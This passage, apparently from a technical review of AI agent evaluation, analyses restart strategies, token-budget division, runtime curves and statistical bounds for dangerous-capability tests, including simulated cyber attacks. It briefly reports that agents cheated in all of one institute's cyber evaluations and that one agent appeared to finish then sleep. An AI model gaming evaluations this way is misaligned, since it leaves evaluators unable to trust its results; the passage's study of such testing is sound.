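In the SWE-agent setting, the predictor did 1.98 percentage points better than random stopping, but 1.75 of those points came from stopping more often on hard issues, where there was less to lose. Choosing between attempts at the same issue contributed only 0.24, so little of the gain is evidence that the predictor recognises failing attempts. An evaluator who compared the monitor only with random stopping, and not with continuing, could have concluded that it was worth using.

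The replay stops attempts only at 20,000 tokens, and it counts each part of the transcript once. An agent rereads its growing history at every step, so later steps can take more compute than early ones, and a restart with a short history may take less than this count suggests. The study also provides little evidence about retrying after an attempt ends by itself and a checker rejects the result. In that case there is no unfinished work to lose, and the usual expected runtime still applies.

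Bulut's experiment gives some further support for continuing. On nine mathematics problems, a small model either continued its own partial reasoning or started again with the same total number of tokens. Continuing had the higher success rate on all nine, with a median advantage of 31 percentage points. However, the nine came from a group in which continuing from that point was already known to succeed most of the time, which biases the comparison in its favour. Fresh attempts with larger token budgets could usually reach a 75% success rate too, which suggests that the partial reasoning mostly saved tokens.

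### A better signal that costs hundreds of attempts

Some unfinished attempts at an issue can be more promising than others, even when prediction is near chance. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured these differences directly in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They reconstructed a coding agent's state at many points in 47 failed attempts, resumed the agent repeatedly from each point, and counted how often it succeeded.

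This showed when a fresh attempt with the remaining budget would be more likely to succeed than continuing. On the affected issues, restarting at that point raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57% in an offline calculation, which assumes that the controller never stops an attempt that would have succeeded. As a check, the experimenters made 240 real restarts from 30 of the failed attempts. The restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

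Restarting is sometimes right, but finding those moments took an average of 331 resumed attempts per failure. Retrying the issue a few times would take far less compute. Shen and colleagues also asked frontier models to read each transcript and mark the first mistake. Restarting at the marked step lowered expected success by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the newest models also marked mistakes in eight of ten successful attempts.

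The opportunity was also limited to a small share of the benchmark. The agent solved 77 of the 150 issues in all eight attempts and 28 in none. Only 21 issues had between two and six successes, and the study took all its failed attempts from those.

Even a good predictor of failure may not improve the solve rate. Jain and Vedam show this with a formula for a monitor that stops failing attempts with probability a and successful ones with probability b. If continuing succeeds with probability q and a restart with probability p, the monitor changes the solve rate by

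(1 − q) × a × p − q × b × (1 − p).

The first term is the share of attempts that would have failed but succeed after a restart, and the second is the share that would have succeeded but fail after one. Suppose q is 0.5 and the monitor correctly identifies 90% of successes and 90% of failures. The monitor then raises the success rate by 35 percentage points if restarts succeed 80% of the time, but lowers it by 5 points if they never succeed.

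### Restarting with the old edits

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) present FailFast-RestartSmart, a system that restarts coding agents without losing all the earlier work. A small monitor stops agents that seem likely to fail. A fresh agent then starts without the old conversation, but it can inspect the abandoned edits and apply them. The edits are not applied by default, and the prompt describes them as unverified. Wang and colleagues don't pass on a written summary because they found that long summaries made the new agent stick to the old reasoning.

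The researchers tested the system with Qwen3.6-27B on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of GitHub issues, with five attempts at each issue. They set the monitor to stop about a quarter of the attempts that would have succeeded. The solve rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8% with the old edits kept, but only to 66.8% with a cold restart, which keeps nothing.

The published percentages correspond to the following counts for the 194 attempts that the monitor stopped.

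| If the attempt had continued | Attempts stopped | Solved after cold restart | Solved with old edits available |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would have succeeded | 80 | 58 | 73 |
| It would have failed | 114 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | 194 | 81 | 106 |

Cold restarts solved 81 and continuing would have solved 80, so stopping these attempts made practically no difference. The monitor seems to have flagged hard issues rather than unlucky attempts, which fits the results of Srinivasan and colleagues. Simulated restarts that pooled all the issues would have used the overall success rate of 66.6% and predicted about 129 successes, far more than the 81 that cold restarts solved.

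In these 194 attempts, the old edits led to 25 more successes than cold restarts. The size of the gain is uncertain because the attempts cover only 100 issues. But two other models also improved more with the edits than without them. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 48.2% to 52.2%, and Gemma 4 31B from 62.2% to 65.2%.

The restarts in the two studies had different budgets, so this is consistent with the replay result. FailFast-RestartSmart gives the new agent a fresh budget, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues subtract the tokens already used. Total token use rose by 43.8% for restarts with the old edits and by 18.2% for cold restarts, partly because the system lets the old agent continue until its edits settle. Cutting it off immediately raised the share of would-be successes lost from 8.8% to 18.8%.

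Keeping old edits doesn't always help. Jain and Vedam tested a system that cleared the conversation after repeated formatting errors but kept all the edits. On four hard issues, it succeeded in none of 20 attempts, compared with one of 20 for the ordinary agent, and cost 57% more. The difference in success rate could easily be chance, and the issues may have been too hard. Making the edits optional may also matter, since an agent that starts with a wrong edit in place must notice the error before it can fix it.

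### Why these restarts are not independent draws

A cold restart begins from the same state as the original attempt, so its chance of success is the issue's solve rate, which an evaluator can estimate from a log of fresh attempts. A restart that keeps the old edits begins from the state the first attempt left. Its chance of success may be high if the first agent had almost fixed the bug, and low if the edits lead the new agent in the wrong direction.

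The counts above are consistent with this. Cold restarts succeeded 72.5% of the time when the stopped attempt would have succeeded and 20.2% when it would have failed. Differences in issue difficulty can explain that gap. When the new agent started from the old edits, the gap widened from 52 to 62 percentage points, which suggests that it also benefited from progress specific to the old attempt.

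The evaluator therefore has to run the real restarts, as with agents that carry notes between attempts, because a log of fresh attempts doesn't record what an agent would do with another attempt's edits. Jain and Vedam make a similar point about their formula, which assumes that each restart is clean and independent.

The whole sequence can still count as a single attempt. It begins from a clean copy of the repository, includes the monitor and any restart with edits, and ends with one final answer. If the next sequence also begins from a clean copy, the two are independent given the issue, and the usual expected runtime applies to complete sequences. COCO likewise treats an optimiser's stopping rule as part of the algorithm.

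Counted this way, FailFast-RestartSmart is less attractive to a user who can check answers and keep retrying. A sequence uses 1.44 times as many tokens as an ordinary attempt and succeeds 71.8% of the time, so each success takes the tokens of 2.0 ordinary attempts. With ordinary attempts alone, each success takes 1.5. Both per-success figures pool all 100 issues. The system makes more sense for a user who can't check the answer and will accept whatever the agent returns, because it gives a higher chance of a correct fix without requiring the user to choose between several candidates.

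## One token budget, one long attempt or ten short ones

In the main coding-agent replays, an attempt and its replacement shared a budget of 75,000 tokens. Some evaluations of frontier models now allow more than a thousand times as many. An evaluator with 10 million tokens for a task can use them all in one attempt or divide them among ten, and the choice can change the score.

McFadyen and colleagues examined this choice as part of a wider study of token budgets. Their main experiment tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Earlier results from two cyber benchmarks brought the totals to twelve models and seven benchmarks. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition. The token caps ranged from 5 million for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, to 100 million for the simulated attack "The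 Last Ones".

In the main experiment, an agent could submit many answers within one attempt. When its history passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. In one condition, the agent received feedback after each answer on whether that answer was right, and the attempt ended at the first right answer. In the other, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. In both conditions, an attempt also ended if a judge model found at least three consecutive answers equivalent.

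Repeated submission raised success rates on all five benchmarks, by between 6 percentage points (on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems) and 17 (on HLE). Feedback made the largest difference on HLE, where resubmitting added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. HLE is also one of the benchmarks where feedback is least realistic, because someone with an expert-level question seldom has an answer key. A programmer with a test suite gets such feedback, but it had no significant effect on eventual success on the command-line tasks of TerminalBench.

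### A runtime distribution without simulated restarts

The success curve from McFadyen and colleagues shows the share of attempts that produce a correct answer within t tokens. Like COCO's curves, it is a cumulative distribution of runtimes, and unsuccessful attempts count in the denominator.

COCO differs in replacing missing runtimes with simulated restarts. For the five invented optimiser runs, three of which succeeded, its curve keeps rising towards 100%. A curve like McFadyen and colleagues', which assumes nothing about what a restart would do, would stop at 60%, the solve rate of a single attempt.

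The curve also somewhat overstates the performance of agents without feedback, because the evaluator credits any right answer, even one the agent later abandons. Counting only the first or last submission lowered solve rates on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a judge model scores against doctors' criteria. Agents there often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

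HealthBench gives partial credit, but the formula counts an attempt as zero until it reaches its own highest score. If an agent scores 0.60 after 10,000 tokens and 0.65 after 2 million, the attempt adds nothing to the curve until 2 million tokens. With a COCO-style set of targets, the 0.60 would count from 10,000 tokens.

The benefit of a larger token budget varies greatly between benchmarks. Raising the cap from 1 million tokens, a common limit, to 10 million added 12 points on FrontierMath. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

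### Dividing the budget

Suppose S(t) is the chance that one attempt at a particular task succeeds within t tokens. If k independent attempts share a budget B equally, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − S(B/k))^k.

As in restart theory, dividing the budget makes no difference if runtimes are exponentially distributed. It lowers the chance of success if every attempt needs a long setup, and raises it if some attempts get stuck permanently. Many tasks probably involve both. In the next table, a hypothetical agent spends 200,000 tokens reading before it can succeed. It then has a 60% chance of being on a workable path. If it is, the number of further tokens it needs is exponentially distributed with a mean of one million.

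| Total budget | One attempt | Two | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 million | 56% | 68% | 67% | 44% |
| 10 million | 60% | 84% | 97% | 98% |

If ten attempts share 1 million tokens, they all fail because none gets past the reading. A single attempt given 10 million tokens will almost certainly have succeeded or got stuck by the end, so it is better to divide that many tokens among fresh attempts.

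McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison for the five main benchmarks, whose token caps went up to 30 million. They used their existing logs rather than running short attempts. For a budget of B tokens split among k attempts, they counted a recorded attempt as successful if its first right answer came within B/k tokens. They then applied the unbiased pass@k estimator from Chen and colleagues to each task and averaged over tasks and models. The table shows the results at each benchmark's cap, which is the total budget for both the one long attempt and the ten short ones.

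| Benchmark | Tasks | Total budget | One attempt | Ten attempts | Budget at which ten overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 10 million | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9–10 million |
| HLE | 100 | 5 million | 0.417 | 0.606 | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 10 million | 0.501 | 0.784 | about 23,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 30 million | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 10 million | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5–10 million |

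On HLE, ten attempts of about 22,000 tokens each already do as well as one attempt of 219,000 tokens. The agents have no tools there, and a fresh attempt can quickly try a different answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, dividing the budget helps only once an attempt has more than 2 million tokens, presumably because each one has to explore the software again.

### How far to trust the gains

The FrontierMath difference is tiny. With six models and twelve tasks, the increase from 0.625 to 0.653 is equivalent to solving 47 of the 72 model-task pairs instead of 45.

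HealthBench has the largest gain, but judging errors may account for much of it. McFadyen and colleagues turned its scores into passes and failures at a threshold of 0.38. When they checked the judge against two stronger models, its scores were more than 0.20 too high on 17% of submissions and more than 0.20 too low on about as many. They argue that these errors cancel in an average, but they don't cancel in pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any attempt clears the threshold. One score that is too high can be enough, even if other attempts are scored too low. If ten answers each deserve 0.20 and the errors are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one scores above 0.40. The errors tend to cluster on the same questions, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

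The HLE gain looks much more reliable. In the same check, only one of 2,186 wrong answers was accepted. At that rate, even 100 wrong submissions would produce a false success about 5% of the time.

Another problem on all five benchmarks is that McFadyen and colleagues pooled attempts with and without feedback to get up to ten per task, since they had only five per condition. They justify this by pointing out that agents receive no feedback before their first submission, but the analysis also counts later submissions, which feedback made much more successful on HLE.

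Pooling attempts made with and without feedback can exaggerate the benefit of dividing the budget. Suppose attempts at a task succeed 50% of the time with feedback and 10% without. Ten attempts, five of each kind, include at least one success 98% of the time. Ten attempts of the same kind include one 99.9% of the time with feedback and 65% without, an average of about 82%. Pooling doesn't change the single-attempt success rate, which is 30% either way.

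The comparison also gives both strategies the same token budget, but they may not use all of it. Without feedback, 98% of HLE attempts ended because the agent kept repeating an answer, and only 2% used all 5 million tokens. A single attempt therefore usually left some of its budget unused, while ten attempts had ten chances to use it. The comparison is still useful to someone who wants the best result within a fixed limit, but it gives little information about the tokens needed per success.

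Newer models generally gained less from dividing the budget. The rank correlation between release date and gain was negative on all five benchmarks, from −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro to −0.73 on TerminalBench. With six models, even −0.73 is weak evidence by itself, because a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur about one time in eighteen by chance. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten attempts than with one.

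Two other findings make the trend plausible. Newer models succeed more consistently on tasks they can solve, so they need a second try less often. They also solve harder tasks, some of which may take more than a tenth of the budget no matter how many times the model restarts.

### Is a long attempt cut short the same as a short one?

The reanalysis assumes that the first million tokens of a 10-million-token attempt look like an attempt capped at 1 million. COCO makes the same assumption, and Tušar and colleagues describe several kinds of optimiser for which it fails. Some save their last evaluations for polishing the best solution, and others set their parameters according to the total budget.

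Their example is a version of differential evolution, an optimiser that improves a population of candidates. On problems with ten variables, it keeps 12 candidates when the budget is 100 evaluations and 48 when the budget is 10,000. The smaller population improves faster at first, so stopping the 10,000-evaluation run after 100 evaluations would underestimate how well the optimiser performs when set up for a budget of 100.

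An agent that adapts its approach to its token budget would cause a similar error. With 10 million tokens, it might read the whole code base before editing anything, while with 1 million it would go straight to the likely bug. Success rates for short attempts estimated from long ones would then be too low, so the reanalysis would underestimate the value of dividing the budget.

If nothing tells the agent its budget, the assumption holds, because the cap can't affect anything the agent does before reaching it. McFadyen and colleagues don't report whether their agents knew their budgets, but it seems likely that they didn't. The prompt after each submission asked the agent to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach, and didn't mention a budget. According to AISI's *setting limits*, part of the documentation for the evaluation software used in the study, the software checks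 the token limit whenever it calls the model, so the limit works even if the agent doesn't know about it.

Other systems deliberately show the model its budget. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows Claude a running countdown of its remaining tokens so that it can prioritise and finish in time. The models listed for it are all newer than the Claude models in the main experiment. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the agent how many tokens remain after every step and also asks it to decide in advance how many the next step will use. Logs of such an agent at one budget aren't a safe guide to how it behaves at another.

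Telling an agent its budget can change its results under the same cap. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with web-search agents by adding a note of the remaining tool calls after each result, along with advice on how to use them. With a limit of 10 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.3% of questions without the note and 12.8% with it. Without the note, raising the limit from 10 to 100 increased accuracy to only 12.6%, because the agent usually stopped after about 14 searches. The gains are a few points at most, and the experiment didn't include the direct test, which would cut a budget-aware agent's long attempts short and compare them with its short ones.

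Models can pace an attempt badly even when given the budget. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, replayed partial attempts to five models and asked how much more budget each would need. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated more often than they overestimated. On attempts that eventually failed, they still tended to predict success after 60% of the budget was gone.

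Newer models differ widely in how well they control their own runtime. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for a stated time on 222 tasks. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable only 1.9 times longer.

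These figures suggest that the error in the reanalysis could be large for one model and negligible for another, but they don't measure it, because asking a model to fill an hour is different from limiting it to an hour. Longer runs also don't necessarily produce more useful work. Astra's score rose on only 23% of tasks between the shortest and longest requests, and in 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish and then slept.

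Tušar and colleagues solve the problem for optimisers by running the algorithm separately at several budgets, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale to limit the total number of evaluations. With ten budgets for every factor of ten, up to a budget of 10,000 evaluations, the runs take fewer than 49,000 evaluations in total. Testing every possible budget would take about 50 million.

The same check would be practical for agents. Ten attempts at each of the four lengths in the reanalysis (the full budget, a half, a fifth and a tenth) would use at most 1.8 times as many tokens as ten full-length attempts. If the short attempts matched the beginnings of the long ones, the evaluator could from then on use that model's long logs instead of running short attempts.

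### Best results from hours or tokens

Evaluators faced this trade-off before budgets reached millions of tokens. RE-Bench (2024), a set of machine-learning research tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, compared agents with human experts under time limits. An agent could use its hours for one long run or several shorter ones, and its best score counted.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, offer a way to choose the number of runs when tasks have graded scores. They rate an agent's best result at each budget on the Elo scale from chess, where a rating difference corresponds to a chance of winning. If n + m attempts are independent, the best one is equally likely to be any of them. The best of n therefore beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m), which corresponds to a difference of

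400 × log₁₀(n/m).

Making ten times as many attempts therefore gains 400 points, whatever the distribution of scores. Continuing a long attempt is better than starting again only while it gains more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

Four agents attempted 14 tasks with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Several gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens at first, but by the largest budgets every agent's average gain over all tasks had fallen below 400. This may be because an agent commits to an approach early and then only refines it, while a fresh attempt can choose a better one.

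On a shape-packing task, Kimi K2.7 fell below the threshold at 38 million tokens. Splitting a budget of 100 million tokens into three attempts gave the best results of the six divisions tested. Three attempts rated 264 points above one long attempt and 355 above ten short ones, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. The paper presents three as its rule's prediction, but the rule divides 100 by 38 and rounds down, which gives two. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives three. The result still supports using an intermediate number of attempts on this task, and a test on a machine-learning task also favoured an intermediate number over both extremes.

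### A curve or a single expected runtime

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a function of compute, stating the rules on submissions, feedback and parallel attempts, and comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. But of 61 published sources they checked to see how evaluators ran these benchmarks, 42 gave no token limit and 34 didn't give the number of attempts per task.

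The token budget can change how fast models appear to improve. AISI estimated that the best models, given 2.5 million tokens per task, succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to 14 hours. The upward trend among models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

An expected runtime may seem to avoid the choice of budget, but it still depends on the cap. In terms of the success curve, the earlier formula for attempts that run to a cap t becomes

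ERT(t) = (∫ (1 − S(u)) du, from u = 0 to t) / S(t).

The integral is the average number of tokens per attempt. For the invented agent from the earlier table, the formula gives the following results.

| Cap per attempt | Solve rate | Expected tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33% | 2.6 million |
| 2 million | 50% | 2.8 million |
| 5 million | 60% | 4.6 million |
| 10 million | 60% | 7.9 million |

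Raising the cap from 5 million to 10 million barely changes the solve rate, but it increases the expected runtime by about 70%, because the stuck attempts run twice as long. A reader who saw only the 7.9 million could think the agent is inefficient when the cap is too high. The curve for this task would let the reader calculate the expected runtime at any lower cap and see that about 1 million tokens per attempt is much better.

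The curve alone doesn't show how many tokens an agent uses per success when failing attempts end early, as most did in this study. Two agents can have the same curve even if one's failed attempts stop after 100,000 tokens and the other's after 5 million, but the second uses far more tokens per success. Evaluators should therefore publish the token count at the end of every failed attempt and at the first right answer in every successful one.

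An expected runtime remains the better summary for a user who can check answers and wants to know how many tokens a success on a particular task will take. It should be reported with the cap and the rule for ending stuck attempts. For a whole benchmark, the curve is safer because its average over tasks still gives the share of attempts that succeed within each budget. A pooled expected runtime may not describe any of the tasks.

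## When no attempt succeeds, or nearly all do

If all twenty attempts at a task fail, an evaluator can't calculate an expected runtime, because there are no successes to divide by. The usual estimator puts pass@k at zero for every k up to 20, and the estimated standard error is also zero. Yet a decision about releasing a model may depend on these tasks. No model had completed "Cooling Tower", one of AISI's two simulated network attacks, until a new checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts in spring 2026.

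### What twenty failures rule out

If the solve rate is p, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the solve rate at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 20 failures with no successes, the bound is 13.9%. For larger n, it is close to 3/n, which *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) calls the rule of three. The chance of at least one success in k further attempts can be as high as 1 − 0.05^(k/n).

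| Failures, no successes | Highest solve rate | Fewest expected attempts | Highest chance of success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 2.2 | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 14% | 7.2 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 34 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 334 | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 2,000 | 5% |

After 20 failures, the expected number of attempts needed to succeed may still be as low as seven, and an attacker with 100 attempts may be almost certain to succeed. Ruling out even a 5% chance that the attacker succeeds at least once takes about 58 failed test attempts for every attempt the attacker can make.

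*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower bound on a probability stays at zero when the event never occurs, so the expected number of attempts could be anything from seven to infinity. With a uniform prior, the average solve rate after 20 failures is 1 in 22, but the average of the expected number of attempts is still infinite.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the same bound and notes that it requires independent trials, with their number fixed in advance. The bound means that a solve rate above 14% would produce 20 failures less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that the solve rate is below 14%. If a temporary fault made all 20 attempts fail together, they count as one failure, and the bound rises to 95%.

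Bounding the success rates of many tasks at once takes more attempts per task than bounding one. If a model fails all 20 attempts at each of 100 tasks, some of those failures may be bad luck. Correcting for this raises the upper bound on each task's success rate from 14% to 32%, so that the bound holds for all 100 tasks together.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Modified agents then solved seven of those 83 at least once in eight runs per task. The paper doesn't attribute these successes to the modifications, because a task with a solve rate of one in ten has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs. Across all 83 tasks, the new runs succeeded 10 times in 664, or 1.5%, and this average is much more informative than eight failures on any one task.

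AISI's optstop tool requires more evidence before stopping when the estimated solve rate is below 1%. It multiplies the width of the uncertainty interval by five before checking whether to stop. With a uniform prior (the tool's own priors differ) and the default precision, that would raise the number of failures needed on one task from about 80 to about 415. Pilditch notes that the main validation never triggered this safeguard, because even the lowest-scoring test had a success rate of about 5%. The large savings found in that validation are therefore weak evidence about what the tool saves on nearly impossible tasks.

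### Four successes against none

Fisher's exact test explains the warning from Hansen and colleagues that 4 successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from none at the 5% level. If two algorithms were equally good, each of the four successes could have fallen in any of their 30 runs. All four would belong to the first algorithm with probability

(15 × 14 × 13 × 12) / (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) = 0.0498.

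The successes could equally all have belonged to the second, so a difference this large in either direction arises by chance about 10% of the time. Five successes against none would be significant, at 4.2%.

With five attempts per task, as in AISI's data, a new model must succeed at least four times on a task where the old one never did for the difference to be statistically significant. A difference of three successes to none would arise by chance 17% of the time.

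That test checks whether two models differ. To show that a model can do a task at all, one genuine success is enough. One success in five attempts puts the solve rate above 1% at 95% confidence, so a success takes at most about 100 attempts on average. The evaluator should first read the transcript to check that the success is genuine, because AISI reports finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

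McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeds at least twice in five attempts, to exclude lucky successes. This rule is reasonable for tracking progress between model generations but too strict for a safety assessment. A task with a solve rate of 10% would miss the threshold 92% of the time, and one with a solve rate of 30% would miss it slightly more than half the time.

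### Successes that only long attempts reach

All these bounds apply only to the protocol tested, including its token cap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with a cap of 50 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks took more than 10 million tokens, and some of those needed nearly the full 50 million. Irregular ran its own cyber evaluations alongside AISI's, with up to 1,000 turns per attempt.

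Suppose a task takes at least 12 million tokens to solve. An evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts capped at 2 million tokens each will see 1,000 failures and conclude, correctly, that the solve rate at that cap is below 0.3%. The same 2 billion tokens would allow 40 attempts capped at 50 million each. If the solve rate at the higher cap is 10%, the chance that at least one of the 40 succeeds is 98.5%.

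There is some evidence that such minimums exist. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, and found that this token count rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These counts are only upper limits on the true minimums, since more runs might find a shorter route, and newer models often need fewer tokens.

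A low success rate at a small cap can also have an explanation that is less worrying for the evaluator's method. AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If every task has those solve rates and failures run to the cap, short attempts use 40 million tokens per success and long ones up to 167 million, so an attacker who can retry should keep attempts short. But if the 5% comes from one task in twenty that the model always solves, short attempts will never solve the other nineteen. The average curve is the same in both cases, so evaluators need results for individual tasks to distinguish them.

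Checking how the failures ended also helps. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, the agent submitted a wrong patch in 93% of unsolved runs on one set of tasks and hit the time limit in only 0.4%, so extending the limit would probably have changed little. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, by contrast, McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models' success curves were still rising at 50 million tokens.

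When even long attempts fail, partial progress can still be informative. AISI counts how many of the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" an agent completes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers instead starting the agent from a prepared state at each milestone of a task. If every attempt then fails, the possibilities this rules out depend on how much progress a failed attempt erases.

Suppose an agent fails ten times at each of four independent milestones, and each failure sends it back to the beginning. The forty failures imply, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for about 165 attempts. If the agent instead keeps the milestones it has passed, the chance stays below 1% for only about seven attempts.

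### When the longest tasks are too easy

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a set reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 80% reliability, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task.

By spring 2026 the tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time under the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the cap, and it solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the cap. AISI says horizons are impossible to calculate without the cap because success rates are too high.

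To estimate an 80% horizon, researchers fit a curve of success rate that falls from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer, then find the task length where it crosses 80%. Without failures on long tasks, the data don't show how steeply the curve falls. For example, two logistic curves can both give 97% success on 12-hour tasks and over 99% on one-hour tasks, while one crosses 80% at 24 hours and the other at 97 hours.

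Six tasks are also a small sample of all 12-hour tasks. A model that could solve 61% of tasks like these would still have a 5% chance of solving all six. More attempts at the same six wouldn't reduce this uncertainty.

Software evaluations have the same problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Adding longer tasks narrows such intervals. When METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, METR had measured how long humans took for only five of the 31.

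METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' capabilities were getting harder to measure.

AISI keeps its token cap partly because it produces enough failures to compare models over time. The horizon therefore measures what a model can do with few tokens, which is useful for tracking a trend but a poor guide to the danger from a well-funded attacker. The later estimate of 14 hours with 50 million tokens is less certain than it looks, because it is longer than any task in AISI's suite in May.

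### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Sometimes a test can measure how close a model came to a behaviour that never appeared. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict how a model would respond to many more queries than they had tested. Their starting point is a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The method works as follows:

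1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to estimate the score that one query in n would exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

In an invented example, the line gives a probability of 10^−6 for the top query in 100 and 10^−4 for the top query in 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the top query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top query in 100,000. Sampling one response to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no successes.

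Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. Fitting a log-normal distribution to all the test queries did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, usually the more harmful error for a safety evaluator, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

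The method assumes that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extreme tail, which extreme-value theory supports only for some distributions and large enough samples. If one query in 50,000 uses a trick that none of the test queries used, the line won't predict it. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones, but real attackers adapt to the model. The experiments covered increases of at most three orders of magnitude, while a deployed model may receive billions of queries.

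Applying the method to cyber agents would be much harder. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific text, which can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling. An agent can solve a task through many sequences of actions, so the evaluator has to estimate its probability of success by sampling. If every attempt at a task fails, the estimated probability is zero and the score is minus infinity, which can't be used to fit a line.

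Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test with sampling, using at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million responses in total. Their forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed 50% were correct in 75% of cases. A million agent attempts would cost $10 million at $10 each, the average cost of AISI's runs with the 50-million-token cap. The forecasts also concern the worst of many queries rather than many attempts at one task. For repeated attempts at one task, the pass@k predictions of Kazdan and colleagues are closer to what an evaluator needs.

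### Reporting a range

An evaluator can replace an undefined or misleading point estimate with a bound. The next table gives one-sided 95% bounds for the results with no successes or no failures, and two-sided 95% intervals for the others.

| Result | Point value for expected attempts | Solve rate | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | undefined | at most 14% | at least 7.2 |
| 1 of 20 | 20 | 0.13% to 25% | 4 to 790 |
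| 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview on "Cooling Tower") | 3.3 | 7% to 65% | 1.5 to 15 |
| 20 of 20 | 1 | at least 86% | at most 1.16 |

Evaluators should report the bound with the token cap, the number of failures that reached it, and the exact model version. If the cap is 50 million tokens, 20 attempts with no successes, all of which reach the cap, imply an expected runtime of at least about 310 million tokens. The version matters because the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed a simulated attack that no earlier model or checkpoint had completed. When even the longest tasks are too easy, evaluators can likewise give a lower limit for the time horizon, with no upper limit until harder tasks are available.

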